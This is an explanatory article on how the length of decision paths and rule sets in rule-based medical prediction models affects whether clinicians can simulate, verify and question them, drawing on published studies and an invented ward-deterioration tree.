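# Length of decision paths in rule-based medical prediction and whether clinicians can follow and check them

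## What a decision path is, and what it means to follow or check one

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns an estimate of what will happen to that patient: whether the kidneys will fail, for example, or how likely death is within the month. Doctors and nurses use these estimates to decide whom to watch closely and whom to treat first. Many models combine their inputs through formulas that nobody could work through at a bedside. A rule-based model reaches its result through a chain of simple tests instead, and a clinician can read the chain: respiratory rate above 24 and lactate above 2, so high risk. (Lactate is a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen.)

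This readability is the usual argument for rule-based models in medicine. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, trace the belief that such models are readable back at least two decades and find that it rests on an expectation that the chains will be short. A clinician can easily take in a chain of two tests, but perhaps not one of twelve. How much harm the extra length does depends on what the clinician is using the chain for and on how researchers count its length.

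### Trees and paths

The most familiar rule-based model is the decision tree. Each condition in the tree, such as "lactate above 2.0", tests one feature of the patient, and the answer determines which condition comes next. The first condition is at the root, and the last answer leads to a leaf, which holds the prediction. A patient's decision path is the sequence of conditions from root to leaf.

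Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Learning Technologies to Study the Compound Effects of Serum Creatinine*, used the records of 12,702 intensive-care patients to build trees of this kind that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They tell the user to start at the root, take the branch that matches the patient, and repeat until there are no more branches.

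A smaller, invented tree is easier to work with. It estimates the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate, and its thresholds and percentages are not based on real data.

| Order | Condition | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Respiratory rate above 20 | Low risk | Go to 2 |
| 2 | Age above 65 | Low risk | Go to 3 |
| 3 | Lactate above 2.0 | Low risk | Go to 4 |
| 4 | Respiratory rate above 24 | Low risk | Go to 5 |
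| 5 | Systolic pressure below 100 | Low risk | Go to 6 |
| 6 | Temperature above 38 | High risk, 41% | High risk, 58% |

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman has a respiratory rate of 26, a lactate of 3.1, a systolic pressure of 92 and a temperature of 38.4. She meets every condition, so her path runs through all six and ends at "high risk, 58%". In a real tree, that percentage would normally be the share of past patients at the same leaf who later deteriorated.

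The path explains why the model gave this result, not why the patient is ill. Rudin (2018) draws this distinction for machine-learning explanations in general in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. For example, one of the kidney trees puts certain patients at high risk when their serum chloride exceeds 113.5. Liu and colleagues state that their results show associations only, so the path does not show that lowering chloride would protect the kidneys.

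### Four things a clinician can do with a path

*Simulation* means working out the result from the tree and the patient's chart, as a nurse might do when the result isn't given. This takes six comparisons for the 71-year-old woman, but only one for a patient who breathes 18 times a minute, because his path ends at the first condition.

More often the screen already displays "high risk, 58%", and the nurse has to decide whether that follows from the conditions and the chart. This is a *consistency check*, which Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) call verification in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* and treat as a separate task from simulation. A single failed condition among the first five refutes "high risk", so a nurse who looks first at the pressure and finds 104 can stop there. Confirming "high risk" requires checking all five conditions, and confirming the 58%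 also requires checking the temperature.

A *counterfactual question* is about whether the prediction would change if one fact were different. If the woman's pressure were 110, she would fail the pressure condition and drop to low risk. If her temperature were 37.2, she would stay at high risk, though at 41%. Such questions are easy to answer with the invented tree because every early exit has the same label. In most trees, a patient who fails a condition enters another branch with further tests, and a display of the original path doesn't show where that branch ends. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that answer "why?" from those that answer "why not something else?".

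The names of these tasks vary between studies. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) used trees that sort animals into classes. Their "explain" task is counterfactual. Respondents said which of an animal's attributes would have to change for it to be put in a different class, which would have to stay the same and which were irrelevant. Their "validate" task is a consistency check on a statement about a whole class of animals rather than a single case.

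The tree and the chart are enough for simulation, consistency checks and counterfactual questions, but *error detection* can require other information. Suppose someone swapped the labels on two tubes, and the lactate of 3.1 belongs to the patient in the next bed. The nurse can still simulate the tree and get high risk, confirm that the displayed result is consistent, and answer the question about the pressure correctly. The prediction is nevertheless unfounded, because it uses another patient's lactate. If the woman's own lactate is 1.4, the tree puts her at low risk. To catch the mistake, the nurse needs evidence that is in neither the tree nor the chart entry, such as a patient who looks too well for that value or a collection time at which nobody drew her blood.

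Such mistakes do occur. *When Numbers Lie*, a case report from November 2025, describes a patient whose haemoglobin result was falsely low. Clinicians presumed severe anaemia and ordered an extensive work-up, and learned only later that an error in collecting the specimen had caused the result. According to the report, clinicians know such errors are possible but rarely think of them first when a result is critically abnormal. One case cannot show how often this happens, but laboratories see enough mix-ups to count them. *Key incidents identified by the Royal College of Pathologists of Australasia* (December 2025) has "wrong patient" as a separate incident category.

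An unfounded prediction may also come true, since the woman could deteriorate whatever her lactate is. A well-founded prediction often fails to come true. When Liu and colleagues set a tree to catch about 80% of kidney injuries, its positive predictive value in cross-validation was 0.116, so about 88 of every 100 patients it flagged did not develop the injury. A clinician at the bedside cannot know the outcome yet, but can notice a reason to distrust the prediction, such as a false input or a relevant fact that the model leaves out.

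A readable path helps people notice omitted facts. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see it. Similarly, a nurse who reads the six conditions of the invented tree can see that none of them concerns the operation her patient had that morning. The path does not help her notice a false input, because it displays a wrong lactate value exactly as it would a correct one. The explanation itself can also be wrong. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) argues, without measuring either effect, that a mistaken explanation of a cardiac risk score could lead to the wrong treatment, and that the mistake may go unnoticed because the explanation seems plausible. Only experiments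 with deliberately wrong predictions can show whether a plausible path hides a wrong prediction in the same way.

Most laboratory tasks cannot test whether people would detect an error. Lage and colleagues had participants judge medicines for imaginary aliens so that nobody could use outside knowledge. This is good design for studying simulation and consistency checks because it isolates the effect of the explanation, but error detection depends on the knowledge it excludes. A finding that people verify short rules faster therefore leaves open whether they would spot the swapped lactate.

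### What "length" can refer to

Even for one tree and one patient, several numbers could pass for the length of the explanation. The invented tree gives these values for the woman of 71 and for the man who breathes 18 times a minute:

| Measure | Woman of 71 | Man with a rate of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Path length (conditions on the path) | 6 | 1 |
| Explanation size (different features on the path) | 5 | 1 |
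| Depth of the tree (its longest path) | 6 | 6 |
| Leaves in the tree | 7 | 7 |
| Rules that apply at once | 1 | 1 |

Path length and explanation size differ for the woman because her path tests the respiratory rate twice. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) introduced explanation size as a separate measure, and the journal version (Cicalese and Laber, 2025) kept it. The two measures can differ widely in real clinical trees. One group of high-risk patients in the kidney study has creatinine between 0.75 and 0.95, chloride between 105.5 and 113.5, and magnesium above 2.35. That makes at least five conditions on three features, and a clinician may well read each pair of bounds as one range.

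Explanation size is more directly linked to wrong inputs than path length is, because it is the number of values that someone has to measure, enter and, if in doubt, look up again. If a path tests the respiratory rate a second time, the nurse has one more step to follow but no new opportunity for a typing error. Rudin points out that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, so if 1% of entries had typing errors, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one among *n* entries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 73% for 130 entries and about 5% for the five values in the invented tree.

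The depth of a tree is the length of its longest path, but many patients have much shorter paths. Souza and colleagues therefore also define an average depth, which weights the depth of each leaf by the number of patients who reach it. If, of 100 ward patients, 60 leave the invented tree at the first condition, 15 at the second, 10 at the third, 5 at the fourth and 4 at the fifth, while 6 go through all six, the average path is just under two conditions long. Yet every patient at high risk has a path of six conditions. An average can therefore make a tree look easy to read even when the predictions that call for action have the longest paths.

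The number of leaves measures the size of the whole tree. A tree of yes-or-no tests with depth *D* can have up to 2ᴰ leaves, so a tree of depth three can have eight, one more than the invented tree, even though its longest path is half as long. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction*, use path length as a stand-in for the effort of inspection, because people usually read predictions one at a time, and report the leaf count separately. The leaf count may matter more to someone who must approve the whole tree before a hospital adopts it. Piltaver and colleagues add "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf a person must consult to answer a given question. It equals the path length for simulation but can be larger for a counterfactual question, since the answer may lie at the end of another branch.

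A rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this prediction", so joining the conditions on a path with "and" turns the path into a rule. The invented tree is equivalent to seven rules, and every patient fits exactly one. In a rule set, which some papers call a decision set, the number of rules that fit can vary from patient to patient. Suppose one rule assigns high risk for a lactate above 2.0 with a pressure below 100, and another assigns high risk for an age above 65 with a respiratory rate above 24 and a temperature above 38. The woman of 71 fits both, so her explanation could be counted as two, three or five conditions long, depending on whether one rule or both are included.

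*Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) proposes a way to count the conditions in each situation. When the rules that fit the patient agree, the count is their average size, here two and a half conditions. When they conflict, the count is the sum of the averages for each prediction, so another two-condition rule that fits her but assigns low risk would bring the total to four and a half. When no rule fits, the count is the size of the entire model, because a reader has to see that every rule fails. Some models put the rules in order and use the first that fits, so the earlier rules count too. In such a model, a four-condition rule that follows two rules of three conditions each has ten conditions to explain.

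That paper also calls its measure "explanation size", but it does not count different features. Lage and colleagues use the phrase for the number of lines in a rule set and the number of terms in each line's output, which is the list of recommended items, not the conditions that lead to it. They separately vary how often conditions recur and how many newly defined concepts, or cognitive chunks, the rules contain. "Signs of shock" would be such a chunk if the rules defined it as low blood pressure together with high lactate. Two studies of "explanation size" may therefore have varied different things, and a result on output terms is at best indirect evidence about a longer chain of conditions.

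### A model's own rules and rules extracted afterwards

In the invented tree, the path is the whole computation, so a nurse who has followed the six conditions has followed all of it (including any condition that the result did not need). In many other systems, a developer trains a complex model, such as a neural network or an ensemble that pools the outputs of many trees, and then derives rules from it. A simple model that approximates a complex one is called a surrogate model. As Lage and colleagues note, a rule set can be the model itself or an approximation of another model, and the two may look identical on a screen.

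The usual measure of the imitation is *fidelity*, how often the surrogate or the extracted rule gives the same prediction as the model it explains. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024), for example, evaluates its rules by both their fidelity to the ensemble and their predictive performance. The two can differ. If a network classifies 85% of patients correctly into two classes and a surrogate agrees with it on 90%, the surrogate's own accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on whether it disagrees with the network on patients the network classified correctly or incorrectly.

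*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* defends extraction as a way to keep the predictive power of modern models while giving hospitals rules they can audit. Rudin rejects the premise, arguing that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful, so the complex model may offer no gain. The kidney data fit her view. At a sensitivity of about 80%, the single tree had a positive predictive value of 0.116, the random forest (an ensemble of trees) 0.119, and logistic regression (a standard weighted formula) 0.137. These results come from one cohort in one database, so they cannot settle the general question.

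She objects to surrogates for two reasons. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user cannot tell when it is wrong. Even a surrogate that always agrees with the model may use different features. For example, it might rely on temperature where the network relies on heart rate, because the two tend to rise together.

This changes what a clinician learns from each of the four tasks. Suppose the invented tree were a surrogate for a neural network, with a fidelity of 90%. Simulation would give the network's prediction for nine patients in ten. If the path led to low risk while the screen displayed the network's "high risk", the failed consistency check might show only that the surrogate's prediction differed from the network's. The counterfactual answer would be even less reliable, because the surrogate switches to low risk at a pressure of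 110, but the network's prediction might not change. A nurse who discovered the swapped lactate would have good reason to discard the path but would not know whether the network had used the lactate.

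## Why paths grow long and how they can be shortened

The usual argument for short paths is that people can keep only a few items in mind at once, and Izza and colleagues give such cognitive limits as the reason why explanations should be succinct. But a nurse at a workstation doesn't have to memorize the path. The conditions stay on the screen, and she can compare them with the chart one at a time, remembering only the current threshold and the value she is looking up. Memory matters more if the path and the chart are on different screens, or if she wants to judge the conditions together, for instance whether this breathing rate, lactate and pressure fit a patient who is sitting up and eating lunch. Memory limits are therefore a reason to expect trouble with long paths, but we can't tell from them at how many conditions the trouble starts.

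Even a reader with a perfect memory has more chances to slip on a longer path. The calculation is the same as for typing errors: if she misreads each condition with independent probability *e*, she reads a path of *n* conditions without a mistake with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

At *e* = 0.02, she would get through three conditions without a slip 94% of the time, six conditions 89% of the time and ten conditions 82% of the time. The 2% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the results change greatly with *e*. For ten conditions, the figure would be 99% at *e* = 0.001 and only 35% at *e* = 0.1.

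The formula assumes that errors are independent, that all conditions are equally easy to read, and that the reader works through the whole path. None of these assumptions holds exactly. A nurse who takes the respiratory rate from the wrong row of the chart will probably get both respiratory conditions of the invented tree wrong. A tired reader may slip more often towards the end, which would make errors on long paths more likely than the formula suggests. On the other hand, many slips are harmless. If the nurse misreads the 71-year-old woman's temperature as 37.4, the nurse still arrives at "high risk". The formula is therefore only a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up, and experiments with readers are needed to measure the real rates.

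### Why trees produce long paths

A tree tests features in a fixed order, and a path contains every test on the way to the leaf, including those the prediction doesn't depend on. Consider a man of 71 with a respiratory rate of 26, a lactate of 3.1 and a systolic pressure of 110. In the invented tree he meets the first four conditions and fails the fifth, which tests blood pressure, so his path to "low risk" has five conditions. His blood pressure alone would have been enough for this prediction, because the tree never classifies a patient with a systolic pressure of 100 or more as high risk.

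Reordering the tests would shorten this patient's path but could lengthen someone else's. With blood pressure at the root, his path would have one condition, but a patient who fails only the age condition might have to pass several others first. Izza and colleagues prove that reordering cannot always remove unnecessary conditions. Their example is a function of *m* yes-or-no features that is true whenever at least one of them is true. Any tree that computes it correctly, even the smallest, must contain a path of *m* conditions that ends in "true", although a single feature is enough to guarantee that result. A sensible clinical rule such as "low risk if any of these findings is absent" has the same form, so it can force a tree to have long paths.

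Training methods also make paths longer. Most algorithms are greedy, meaning that at each point they choose the test that best separates the remaining cases, without considering later tests. Zhang, Santolucito and Piskac (2020) point out in *Succinct Explanations with Cascading Decision Trees* that this leaves long paths for the cases that end up in the lower levels. In the invented tree, those cases are the high-risk patients, whose paths a clinician has most reason to read.

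Paths can grow long when a tree's depth is not limited. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. They limited Interpretable AI to a depth of six, while ITI pruned its trees but had no depth limit. On the "mortality" dataset, which has 118 features and more than 13,000 records, the ITI tree had 433 paths, the longest with 26 conditions. Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for the depth-six tree. The programs differ in other ways too, so this two-point gap is not a clean estimate of the benefit of extra depth, but it suggests that developers can sometimes cut very long paths with little loss of accuracy.

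### Removing conditions that do not affect the result

Some paths can be shortened without changing the tree or losing information. Two of the six conditions on the 71-year-old woman's path concern her respiratory rate: above 20 breaths a minute and above 24. Anyone who meets the second condition also meets the first, so the first can be dropped, which leaves five conditions.

The temperature condition only separates two leaves that are both labelled "high risk". Dropping it leaves four conditions and the same class, but the display no longer shows whether the risk is 58% or 41%. This could matter when intensive care has only one free bed. At *e* = 0.02, the two steps together raise the chance of an error-free reading from 89% to 92%.

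No further condition can go. If her pressure could take any value, she might fall into a low-risk leaf, and the same is true of her age, lactate and respiratory rate. The four remaining conditions are a *sufficient reason* for the prediction. Formally, let *f*(*x*) be the class that the tree assigns to a patient *x*, and let *c* be the class of the patient in question. A set *S* of conditions that this patient meets is sufficient if

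for every possible patient *x*: if *x* meets all the conditions in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *c*.

Izza and colleagues also require that no smaller part of *S* be sufficient, and they call the result an abductive explanation. "Every possible patient" means every combination of values, including those that no real patient has ever had. A sufficient reason guarantees what the model will predict, but it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct for the patient.

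A computer can find such a reason by testing the features on the path one at a time. It lets a feature take any value and checks whether a leaf with a different class can now be reached. If not, it removes the feature permanently. The order of testing can affect which features remain. The result never contains a superfluous feature, but a shorter sufficient reason may exist, and finding the shortest one is a much harder computation. For the trees in the 2020 paper, removing the redundancy from a whole tree took at most 5.4 seconds on a laptop. Accuracy doesn't change because the tree itself is left as it was.

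A path can also leave out a good reason for the prediction. Suppose another patient is 60 years old and has a blood pressure of 110. He exits at the age condition, so his path includes his age but not his blood pressure, which would have kept him at low risk anyway. If a nurse discovers that he is 70, the age condition on his path is false, but the tree would still put him at low risk.

Redundant conditions were common. In the 2020 experiments, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one feature that was unnecessary for determining the class. For one heart-disease dataset with 302 records, ITI built a tree with only eight paths, and 87% of them contained an unnecessary feature. These redundant paths covered 81% of the feature space, meaning all possible combinations of values. The share of patients they covered may differ, because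 real patients cluster in some combinations and never show others.

In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues examined published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, which algorithms had made as small as possible to make them easier to read. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in these trees contained redundant tests. In a tree that classifies final positions in noughts and crosses, one path tests five squares, although two of them are enough to guarantee the answer.

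These percentages count every path with at least one redundant condition, so they don't show how much shorter the paths become. The heart-disease tree was only four levels deep, and no path had more than half of its conditions redundant, so removing redundancy could save at most two conditions. In the 26-level mortality tree, paths with redundancy lost 19% of their conditions on average. At that rate, a path of 20 conditions would still have 16, so removing redundancy does not make very long paths short, at least in these trees. For some larger datasets, however, the 2022 paper reports paths with more than seven redundant features for every necessary one.

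These counts also treat every prediction as a class. If the prediction is a percentage, as on many clinical displays, the woman's temperature is not redundant. A developer who wants to shorten paths in this way must first decide which differences in risk a clinician does not need to see.

### Training for shorter paths

To shorten paths further, a developer has to build a different tree. Izza and colleagues mention average path length as one of the criteria that earlier tree-building methods optimised. In its simplest form, training then minimises

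prediction error + λ × average path length,

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter average. A λ of zero gives an ordinary tree, and a very large λ gives a tree with hardly any conditions.

Minimising the average path length is a poor way to help people check alarms. Deleting the temperature test from the invented tree removes one condition from every high-risk path, but lowers the average for the 100 ward patients only from 1.96 to 1.90. An algorithm that minimises the average would gain far more by rearranging the tests near the root, where most patients' paths end.

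Souza and colleagues instead aim to reduce explanation size, the number of different features on a path. Their algorithm, SER-DT, builds on CART, a widely used tree-building algorithm. CART scores each candidate test by the Gini impurity of the groups it would create, which is zero if everyone in a group belongs to the same class and high if the classes are mixed, and picks the test with the lowest score. SER-DT multiplies the score by a factor below one if the path has already used the feature, so it can choose that feature over a new one with a slightly better score. For example, suppose the factor is 0.97 and the path has already tested respiratory rate. If a test on temperature, a new feature, scores 0.300 and another test on respiratory rate scores 0.305, the respiratory rate score is adjusted to 0.296, and the tree tests respiratory rate again.

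On 20 datasets, with a maximum depth of six and the factor at 0.97, SER-DT's explanations averaged 2.93 features, compared with 3.97 for CART. The largest explanation for each dataset averaged 4.69 features, compared with 5.19 for CART. SER-DT's average explanation was no larger than CART's on any dataset, and it was at least a quarter smaller on nine. Average accuracy was 82.3% for SER-DT and 82.2% for CART, though these averages could hide a loss on individual datasets. Lower factors shortened the explanations further but began to reduce accuracy.

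Using fewer features on a path can require more tests. Souza and colleagues prove that there is always a tree with the smallest possible explanation size and a depth of at most 2*d* + log₂ *n*, where *d* is the smallest possible depth and *n* is the number of cases. For 1,024 patients and a *d* of six, a path in that tree has at most 22 conditions. They also show that some trade-off between explanation size and depth is unavoidable. The extra tests may not matter much to a reader, because a display can merge them into one range per feature.

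Zhang and colleagues shorten only the paths that end in a positive result, such as "malignant". They replace one large tree with a sequence of small ones, called a cascade. The algorithm first trains a tree of at most three levels and counts a leaf as positive if at least 80% of the training cases in it are positive. It then removes the positive cases in those leaves, trains another small tree on the remaining cases, and repeats this until a tree has no positive leaf. A new patient goes through the trees in order, and the first tree that gives a positive result supplies the explanation.

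The path through that one tree alone guarantees the result. If the patient's other features changed, an earlier tree might classify her as positive first, but the result would be the same. However, anyone simulating the cascade from the beginning must also work through the earlier trees.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method shortens explanations for positive cases by over 40.8%, although the three reductions in their table average 40.5%. Only one of the three datasets is medical. Recall in the table below is the share of truly positive cases that the model finds.

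| Dataset | Average path, ordinary tree | Average path, cascade | Accuracy, ordinary tree | Accuracy, cascade | Recall, ordinary tree | Recall, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.66 | 1.99 | 93.2% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 86.6% |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.69 | 1.42 | 85.9% | 88.7% | 80.2% | 80.9% |
| Sonar | 3.81 | 1.94 | 74.3% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 55.9% |

Accuracy on the sonar data fell by eight points, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that performance does not suffer overall. On the breast-cancer data, accuracy rose slightly because the cascade raised fewer false alarms, but it missed an average of 5.6 of the roughly 42 malignant tumours in each test round, while the ordinary tree missed 4.0. The average explanation became shorter by only two thirds of a condition. By the formula above, that makes almost no difference to reading errors, and few hospitals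 would accept more missed cancers to shorten explanations this little. The sample is small, so the difference in missed tumours could be partly due to chance. In a further test, on predicting whether software builds would fail, explanations became only 5.6% shorter.

The other drawback is that the algorithm returns no path for negative results. A patient is negative only if every tree in the sequence fails to flag her as positive, so a complete explanation would have to include her path through all of them. The developers chose to omit these paths, reasoning that positive results are the ones that lead to further tests, but a clinician who doubts a negative result therefore has no path to check.

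### When many short rules apply

Another approach is to use several short rules. In *Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning*, Valente, Henriques and colleagues (2021) trained 100 trees with at most three levels, turned their paths into rules, and kept the 3 to 20 most useful ones. All the selected rules then vote on every patient.

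Performance here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. On heart-disease data, a single decision tree reached 0.79 and an unrestricted forest 0.90. Five short rules reached 0.85, and fifteen matched the forest. The rules did less well on diabetes data, where three rules scored 0.70, below the single tree's 0.73, and twenty reached 0.80, below the forest's 0.83.

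Valente and colleagues compare their 15 rules with the 24 in the average heart-disease tree and the 1,230 in the forest. The comparison is fair for someone who wants to approve the whole model, but misleading for someone reading one patient's prediction. In a tree, each patient fits exactly one of the 24 rules. In Valente and colleagues' model, all 15 rules vote, and with up to three conditions each, they can contain up to 45 conditions.

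The votes are also harder to follow than the rules. If a patient doesn't meet a rule's conditions, the rule counts as a vote for the opposite class. One of the diabetes rules votes "no diabetes" for people aged 26 or younger whose body-mass index and skinfold thickness are below certain limits, so a healthy 30-year-old gets a vote for diabetes from it. A separate statistical model for each rule estimates whether that rule will be right for this patient, and a favourable estimate doubles the rule's weight. Suppose three rules vote yes, no and yes. With equal weights, the probability of disease is two thirds. If only the first two rules get favourable estimates, it falls to (2 + 0 + 1) / 5, or 60%. A clinician could check all nine conditions without learning where the weights came from.

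The problem of too many rules is most extreme in an asthma system at the University of Washington. A complex model predicts which adults with asthma will need emergency or inpatient care for it in the next 12 months, and a separate program looks for rules that fit each patient the model flags. Each rule can have at most five conditions. At least half of the past patients who fit a rule must have gone on to need such care, and the rule must fit at least 1% of all past patients who needed it. Even with these limits, correctly flagged patients with at least one matching rule had over 5,000 on average, most of them variations on one another.

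Zhang and Luo (2021), in *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters*, developed a way to choose which rules to display first, with three as the suggested number. Each rule receives a score:

score = *C* + *S* − *N* + 50*V* + 100*A*.

*C* is the rule's confidence, the share of matching past patients who had the outcome. *S* reflects how many of the patients with the outcome the rule covers, and *N* is its number of conditions. The method rescales all three to between 0 and 1 for each patient. *V* measures variety, and *A* is 1 if the rule contains something a clinician could act on and 0 otherwise. Every rule in this dataset was actionable, so *A* did not affect the order.

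With these weights, length changes a rule's score by at most one point, whereas variety can add up to 50. *V* is the average of e⁻⁵ᵗ over the rule's conditions, where *t* is the number of times a condition has already appeared in higher-ranked rules. A new condition contributes 1 to this average, and one that has appeared once contributes about 0.007. If one condition is repeated, a two-condition rule therefore gets about 25 points for variety and a five-condition rule about 40, so the longer rule scores higher whatever the values of *C*, *S* and *N*. The formula can thus systematically favour long rules once some repetition is unavoidable, even though it penalises length.

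In one of the paper's examples, a patient's top rule has a single condition, seven or more emergency visits for asthma in the past year. Of the 51 past patients who met it, 39 needed hospital care for asthma again. Another patient's three rules have four, five and five conditions. One condition appears twice, so there are 13 different facts to check.

Zhang and Luo tested how sensitive the selection is to the weights. Varying the weight for shortness between 0 and 10 changed less than 20% of the distinct conditions in the top three rules, while switching off variety changed 44%. These tests show that the ranking is stable, but not that clinicians find the top three rules more useful than another three. Zhang and Luo illustrated the output with eight patients they had chosen as informative. The limits on the rules also meant that 19 of the 153 patients the model correctly flagged in the test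 year matched no rule.

Unlike a sufficient reason, the rules also don't guarantee the model's prediction, because the program derives them from the outcomes of past patients rather than from the model's calculations. A patient may fit a rule perfectly even though the model flagged her for a different reason.

Counting conditions understates the work of checking such rules. A clinician can compare a lactate with 2.0 at a glance, but *A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing to Aid Automatically Explaining Machine Learning* (Luo, 2021) gives an example that takes more work, "two emergency visits related to asthma in the past 12 months". A patient may have had more than 100 encounters in that time, and a visit counts if asthma is among its diagnoses, even if it isn't the main one. In Luo's sample record, the main diagnoses at the two relevant visits are a viral infection and a collapse. The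 standard list of visits doesn't display diagnoses at all, so the clinician would have to find the emergency visits and open each one.

Luo proposes linking every condition to the records behind it, so that one click would bring up those two visits. His paper describes a plan and does not measure how much time this would save. If it worked, it might help clinicians check a path more than removing a condition or two would, because each condition would be easier to verify.

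### The cost of a shorter path for checking

Izza and colleagues argue that unnecessary conditions may keep a physician from focusing on the symptoms that are crucial for the diagnosis. They are clearly right about one kind of checking, which is verifying the patient's values. The 71-year-old man in the earlier example is at low risk because his systolic pressure is 110, and his sufficient reason has one condition, "pressure not below 100". The nurse needs to verify only that value, since no mistake in his age, lactate or respiratory rate could change the class as long as the pressure is correct. With the full path, she would have to read five conditions and couldn't tell which of them matters.

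But she may also want to know whether the tree is right about him. The full path would remind her that he is breathing more than 24 times a minute and that his lactate is above 2.0. The display can logically omit both conditions, but they are odd findings in a patient at low risk, and a good nurse would question them. She might ask why his pressure is normal. Perhaps he is receiving a drug that raises it, which the tree does not take into account. She would have no reason to ask if she saw only "Low risk, because the pressure is not below 100."

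Something similar can happen with the asthma rules. The hospital's problem list described one patient's asthma as minor, while two of the top three rules mentioned her many asthma diagnoses and their severity. Zhang and Luo suggest that a user could have noticed the list was wrong from this mismatch. Whether anyone would notice depends on which three matching rules appear on the screen.

The method of shortening also affects how much information a clinician loses. If a program has only removed redundant conditions from the display, the full path still exists, and the screen can show the sufficient reason first with the other conditions below it. A tree trained to use fewer features may never test lactate. The nurse can still look it up in the chart, but the explanation won't prompt her to.

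## Experiments on the length of rule sets

Shortening an explanation usually has drawbacks, such as a few missed tumours in the cascade or a lactate value that no longer prompts the nurse to ask a question. Whether the shorter version is still better depends on how much trouble the extra length causes. A group at Harvard University and Google Brain measured this in two rounds of experiments on rule sets. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reported the first round. Lage and colleagues reported the second a year later, and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is a shorter, peer-reviewed account of the same experiments.

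### Medicine for aliens

The researchers told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out how to treat each one. The screen displayed an alien's symptoms, the rules for treating it and a list of the drugs in each class. Each fictional drug's name began with the same letter as its class. The antibiotics, for example, were Aerove, Adenon and Athoxin. In another version with the same logic, the system recommended meals instead of medicines.

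In one recipe question from 2018, the rules defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and the last rule recommended fruit and grains for a windy weekend. The question described an alien who was coughing on a weekend, so a meal of fruit and grains was consistent with the rules.

Because the questions were about aliens, participants could not answer from outside knowledge. With real patients, a participant might recognise that an antibiotic suits an infection and answer correctly without reading the rules. Each question was also about a new alien, which discouraged participants from carrying anything over from earlier questions.

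The 2018 round had only consistency checks. The 2019 round added simulation and counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug's effectiveness would change if the alien were anxious instead of hoarse. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Two experiments tested length, one with medicines and one with meals. The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the output of each line had 2 or 5 terms, such as classes of drugs. Each participant answered one question of each type for each of the six combinations of lines and terms, 18 in total.

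Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits from the analysis. They kept only people who answered all three questions in one of two practice sets correctly, and they dropped six more who took over five minutes on a single question. This left 69 people in the medical length experiment and 59 in the recipe one. Some of those excluded were rushing to get paid, but the researchers also suspect that the tasks were hard for laypeople, because they had designed them for expert users.

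The remaining participants were therefore neither clinicians nor typical laypeople. They had already shown that they could apply such rules. If long rule sets mainly confuse people who find the logic difficult, the practice questions removed many of the people who would have shown the largest effect.

### What an extra line costs

In the medical version, each additional line added 1.17 seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took about nine seconds longer than two. Each additional output term added 2.35 seconds. People also rated longer rule sets as harder to use, by 0.05 points per line on a five-point scale, or 0.4 points between two lines and ten. The number of lines had no detectable effect on how many answers were correct.

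The published text and table disagree about the effect on time. According to the text, it was statistically significant only for recipes. In the table, the medical result is significant (p = 0.000014), while the recipe result of 1.01 seconds per line (p = 0.003) does not meet the strict threshold the researchers used because they ran many tests. A workshop paper by Lage and colleagues on the recipe experiments alone gives the same figures as the table, so the medical and recipe results are probably swapped in the text.

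In the medical length experiment, the type of question mattered more than the number of lines. A consistency check took 10.5 seconds longer than a simulation, and a counterfactual question took 21 seconds longer, which is more than twice the time added by eight extra lines. People also got significantly more counterfactual questions wrong.

The two rounds did not give the same answer on accuracy. This table compares their results for the medical version.

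| Change to the rules | Time, Narayanan and colleagues | Time, Lage and colleagues | Accuracy, 2018 | Accuracy, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 s | +1.2 s | Lower | No detectable change |
| One more output term | +1.7 s (not significant) | +2.4 s | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| One more cognitive chunk | +4.6 s | +6.0 s | Higher | No detectable change |
| Chunks inside the lines, not defined separately | −11.8 s | −13.0 s | No detectable change | No detectable change |
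| One more repetition of the inputs | +2.1 s (not significant) | +1.9 s (not significant) | No detectable change | No detectable change |

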